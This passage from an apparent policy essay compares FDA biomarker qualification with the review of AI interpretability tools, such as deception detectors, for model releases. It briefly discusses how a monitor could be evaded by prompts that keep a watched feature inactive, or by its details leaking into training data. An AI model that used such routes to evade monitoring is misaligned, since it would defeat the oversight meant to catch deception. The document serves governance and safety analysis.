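Sekar and Siegel responded for the FDA in a short article, *Advancing Biomarker Qualification* (2026). According to Friends of Cancer Research, the agency acknowledged that limited resources and competing priorities can affect review times, and described efforts to improve the program's operations and its contact with applicants. Pink Sheet reports that FDA representatives gave a similar explanation at a public meeting in December 2025, saying that reviews stall when staff shortages make specialists unavailable.

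In February 2026, the FDA published a revised outline of what a letter of intent should contain and updated its process for requesting meetings, according to its *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* page.

A shortage of reviewers explains the slow reviews better than it explains the longest delay, the 32 months that applicants take after the FDA accepts their letter. The agency could still be causing some of that delay. Michael Montalto, who had helped take AIM-NASH through the program, complained at a Friends of Cancer Research meeting in February 2026 (covered by Pink Sheet) about not knowing what validation the FDA would accept. Clearer instructions could shorten the wait, but applicants would still have to pay for studies and find patients.

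#### Setting these times against model releases

The three medians in the table add up to roughly 52 months before applicants submit their full package. The total is only rough because the medians come from different sets of projects. A developer that replaced its model every six months would release eight successors in that time, and five in the 32 months for preparing a plan alone.

Interpretability researchers could work much faster than this because they don't have to recruit patients or wait for a disease to progress, and they can run thousands of prompts in a day. The slow part would probably be making realistic flawed models and agreeing on what counts as a detection. Much of that work is reusable, so it makes sense to do it before a particular model is ready and leave only the measurements for the weeks before release.

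A central program that qualified features or probes one at a time would still be a poor fit, because the developer might have stopped using the model by the time the program finished. Pink Sheet reports a more promising idea from Tala Fakhouri, who formerly worked on data science and AI at the FDA. The agency would qualify the measuring method once, and each company would show that the measurement is clinically valid for its own disease. An interpretability counterpart could be a standard procedure for building a probe and choosing its cutoff. Each developer would then only have to measure the resulting probe's error rates on its own model.

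### Evidence accepted for one drug or one release

Most drug companies avoid the qualification program. They present their evidence for a biomarker in the application for a particular drug, and the FDA accepts or rejects the biomarker for that drug. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* calls this the most common and pragmatic way to bring a biomarker into drug development.

For surrogate endpoints, companies use this route much more than formal qualification. By January 2026, the FDA had formally qualified one surrogate endpoint, which uses bone density to judge osteoporosis drugs. Four years earlier, FDA staff reported that the agency already used surrogate endpoints in more than 100 combinations of disease or use and patient population. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes the public table that lists them.

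Accepting interpretability evidence for a single model release would be the closest equivalent. It has the same main advantages. The developer can fit the validation to its release schedule, and the reviewers only have to decide about one model and one use.

It also allows more confidentiality. Companies dislike that the qualification program is public, and small technology firms may regard the details of their tools as trade secrets. According to Pink Sheet, John Stone, a former congressional aide who worked on the Cures Act, said that early versions of the act also included a private route. Industry favored that route, but the FDA opposed it because of the resources it would need. Stone thinks the program lost some of its support when the private route was dropped.

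AI developers have a safety reason for secrecy that most biomarker developers lack. If a developer publishes exactly which feature its monitor reads, someone could design prompts that keep the feature inactive, or the description could end up in the next model's training data. This is a good reason to keep the tool confidential. But the developer can publish the monitor's error rates and the kinds of deception it misses without revealing the feature, so confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold that information.

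#### What companies lose without reuse

Other companies learn less under the single-drug route. Friends of Cancer Research points out that evidence from abandoned drugs often disappears, even when it contains useful information about a biomarker. People may also blame the biomarker when a trial fails because of a bad design or assay. Later companies then repeat work or avoid a biomarker that would have helped them.

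Companies may also prefer not to run new tools that could reveal problems. Montalto says drug developers worry about adding an experimental biomarker to a trial because the FDA could use the results against them. An AI developer has a similar incentive to avoid running a new deception detector shortly before release. If the detector raises an alarm, the developer has to investigate or explain why it didn't.

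Interpretability tools can be reused less than biomarkers. A company that qualifies a kidney marker helps every competitor that tests drugs for effects on human kidneys, but a probe for one company's model is useless for another's. Competitors could still benefit from the methods for making flawed models, the labeled examples and the record of what failed. A process that qualifies a tool for a single release could therefore keep most of the benefits of reuse if it required developers to share these materials.

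The FDA is trying something similar with its biomarker incubator, the project behind its 2026 request for data on the six kidney proteins. AgencyIQ reports that the agency wants a platform to collect and analyze data on biomarkers, including some that nobody is trying to qualify. AI developers could similarly contribute to a shared collection of flawed models. They would have to keep part of it secret from the people who build detectors, since a detector tuned on the whole collection could pass every test and still miss new flaws.

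A public list like the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints would help too. Each entry could name the model, the tool and its measured error rates, and the decision the tool supported. Entries would need updating if an incident later revealed a flaw the tool had missed. Readers would have to treat the list as a record of past decisions, not as permission for new ones. Duke-Margolis notes a related problem, that companies can find it hard to tell how the FDA's acceptance of a biomarker for an earlier drug will affect a later review.

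### Who could review the statements

In drug development, one organization usually gathers the evidence and another judges it. C-Path's consortium assembled the data on GLDH, for instance, and the FDA decided whether they were good enough. Janet Woodcock, a former acting commissioner of the agency, thinks that after its recent staff losses, other organizations will have to lead in developing biomarkers. "There's no necessity it is FDA," she said, according to Pink Sheet. But she was talking about developing biomarkers, not approving them. Companies would have much less reason to trust a qualified biomarker if its developers had also approved it.

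Four kinds of reviewer could judge a context-of-use statement for an interpretability tool. The table is an assessment of what each would need, not a description of their current powers.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer would need to inspect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff, outside the team that built the tool | Everything the builders used | They already have access and can work quickly | Their employer loses money if they delay a release |
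| Outside evaluators working inside the company | The model's activations, the tool, the test results and the training records | They can repeat the experiments without the weights leaving the company | The company may choose them and limit what they see |
| A government institute | The same, or the results of tests it designs itself | It can compare developers and keep a set of secret test models | It needs scarce specialists and, often, the developer's cooperation |
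| An auditor appointed under a law | Whatever the law allows | The developer can't simply refuse | The law may cover documents and procedures but not the model |

A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its figures. To check the figures themselves, the reviewer has to run the tool, which requires access to the model's activations. The developers of most leading models don't publish the weights, but Seth and Sankarapu's secure hardware could allow such checks without giving the reviewer a copy of the model.

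What an auditor checks depends on the wording of the law. Suppose a law requires the auditor to check that a developer followed its own published safety plan, and the plan promises to run a deception detector before each release. The developer would pass by running the detector, even if the detector had a sensitivity of 10%. A context-of-use statement in the plan would give the auditor something more useful to check, such as whether the developer tested the detector on the new model and met the promised sensitivity.

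Expertise is as hard to supply as access. Fakhouri says the FDA often lacks the mix of skills needed to assess submissions, and that submissions with AI components may go to the agency's device center and eventually come back to its drug center. Six people reviewed DeepMind's scheming safety case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. That is roughly 78 working days in total, and they didn't repeat the developer's experiments. Few institutions could do that much work for every release from every developer.

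Reviewers could save effort by matching the review to how much people rely on the tool. Nobody outside a research team needs to approve a feature used only to suggest hypotheses. For a monitor, review by the developer's own staff might be enough if they publish the error rates and outsiders can spot-check them. A release claim justifies the full 78 days or more, because the company gains from a favorable answer and the public bears much of the harm if that answer is wrong.

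Whoever approves the release also has to give weight to the reviewers' conclusion. Friends of Cancer Research reports that drug companies don't know whether the FDA staff who review their drugs will accept even a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. With interpretability tools, the danger is instead that an executive may rely on a tool for more than its reviewers approved. If the reviewers approved a detector only to corroborate other evidence, the developer should have to tell them when it cites the detector as the main evidence for a release, and give them time to object.
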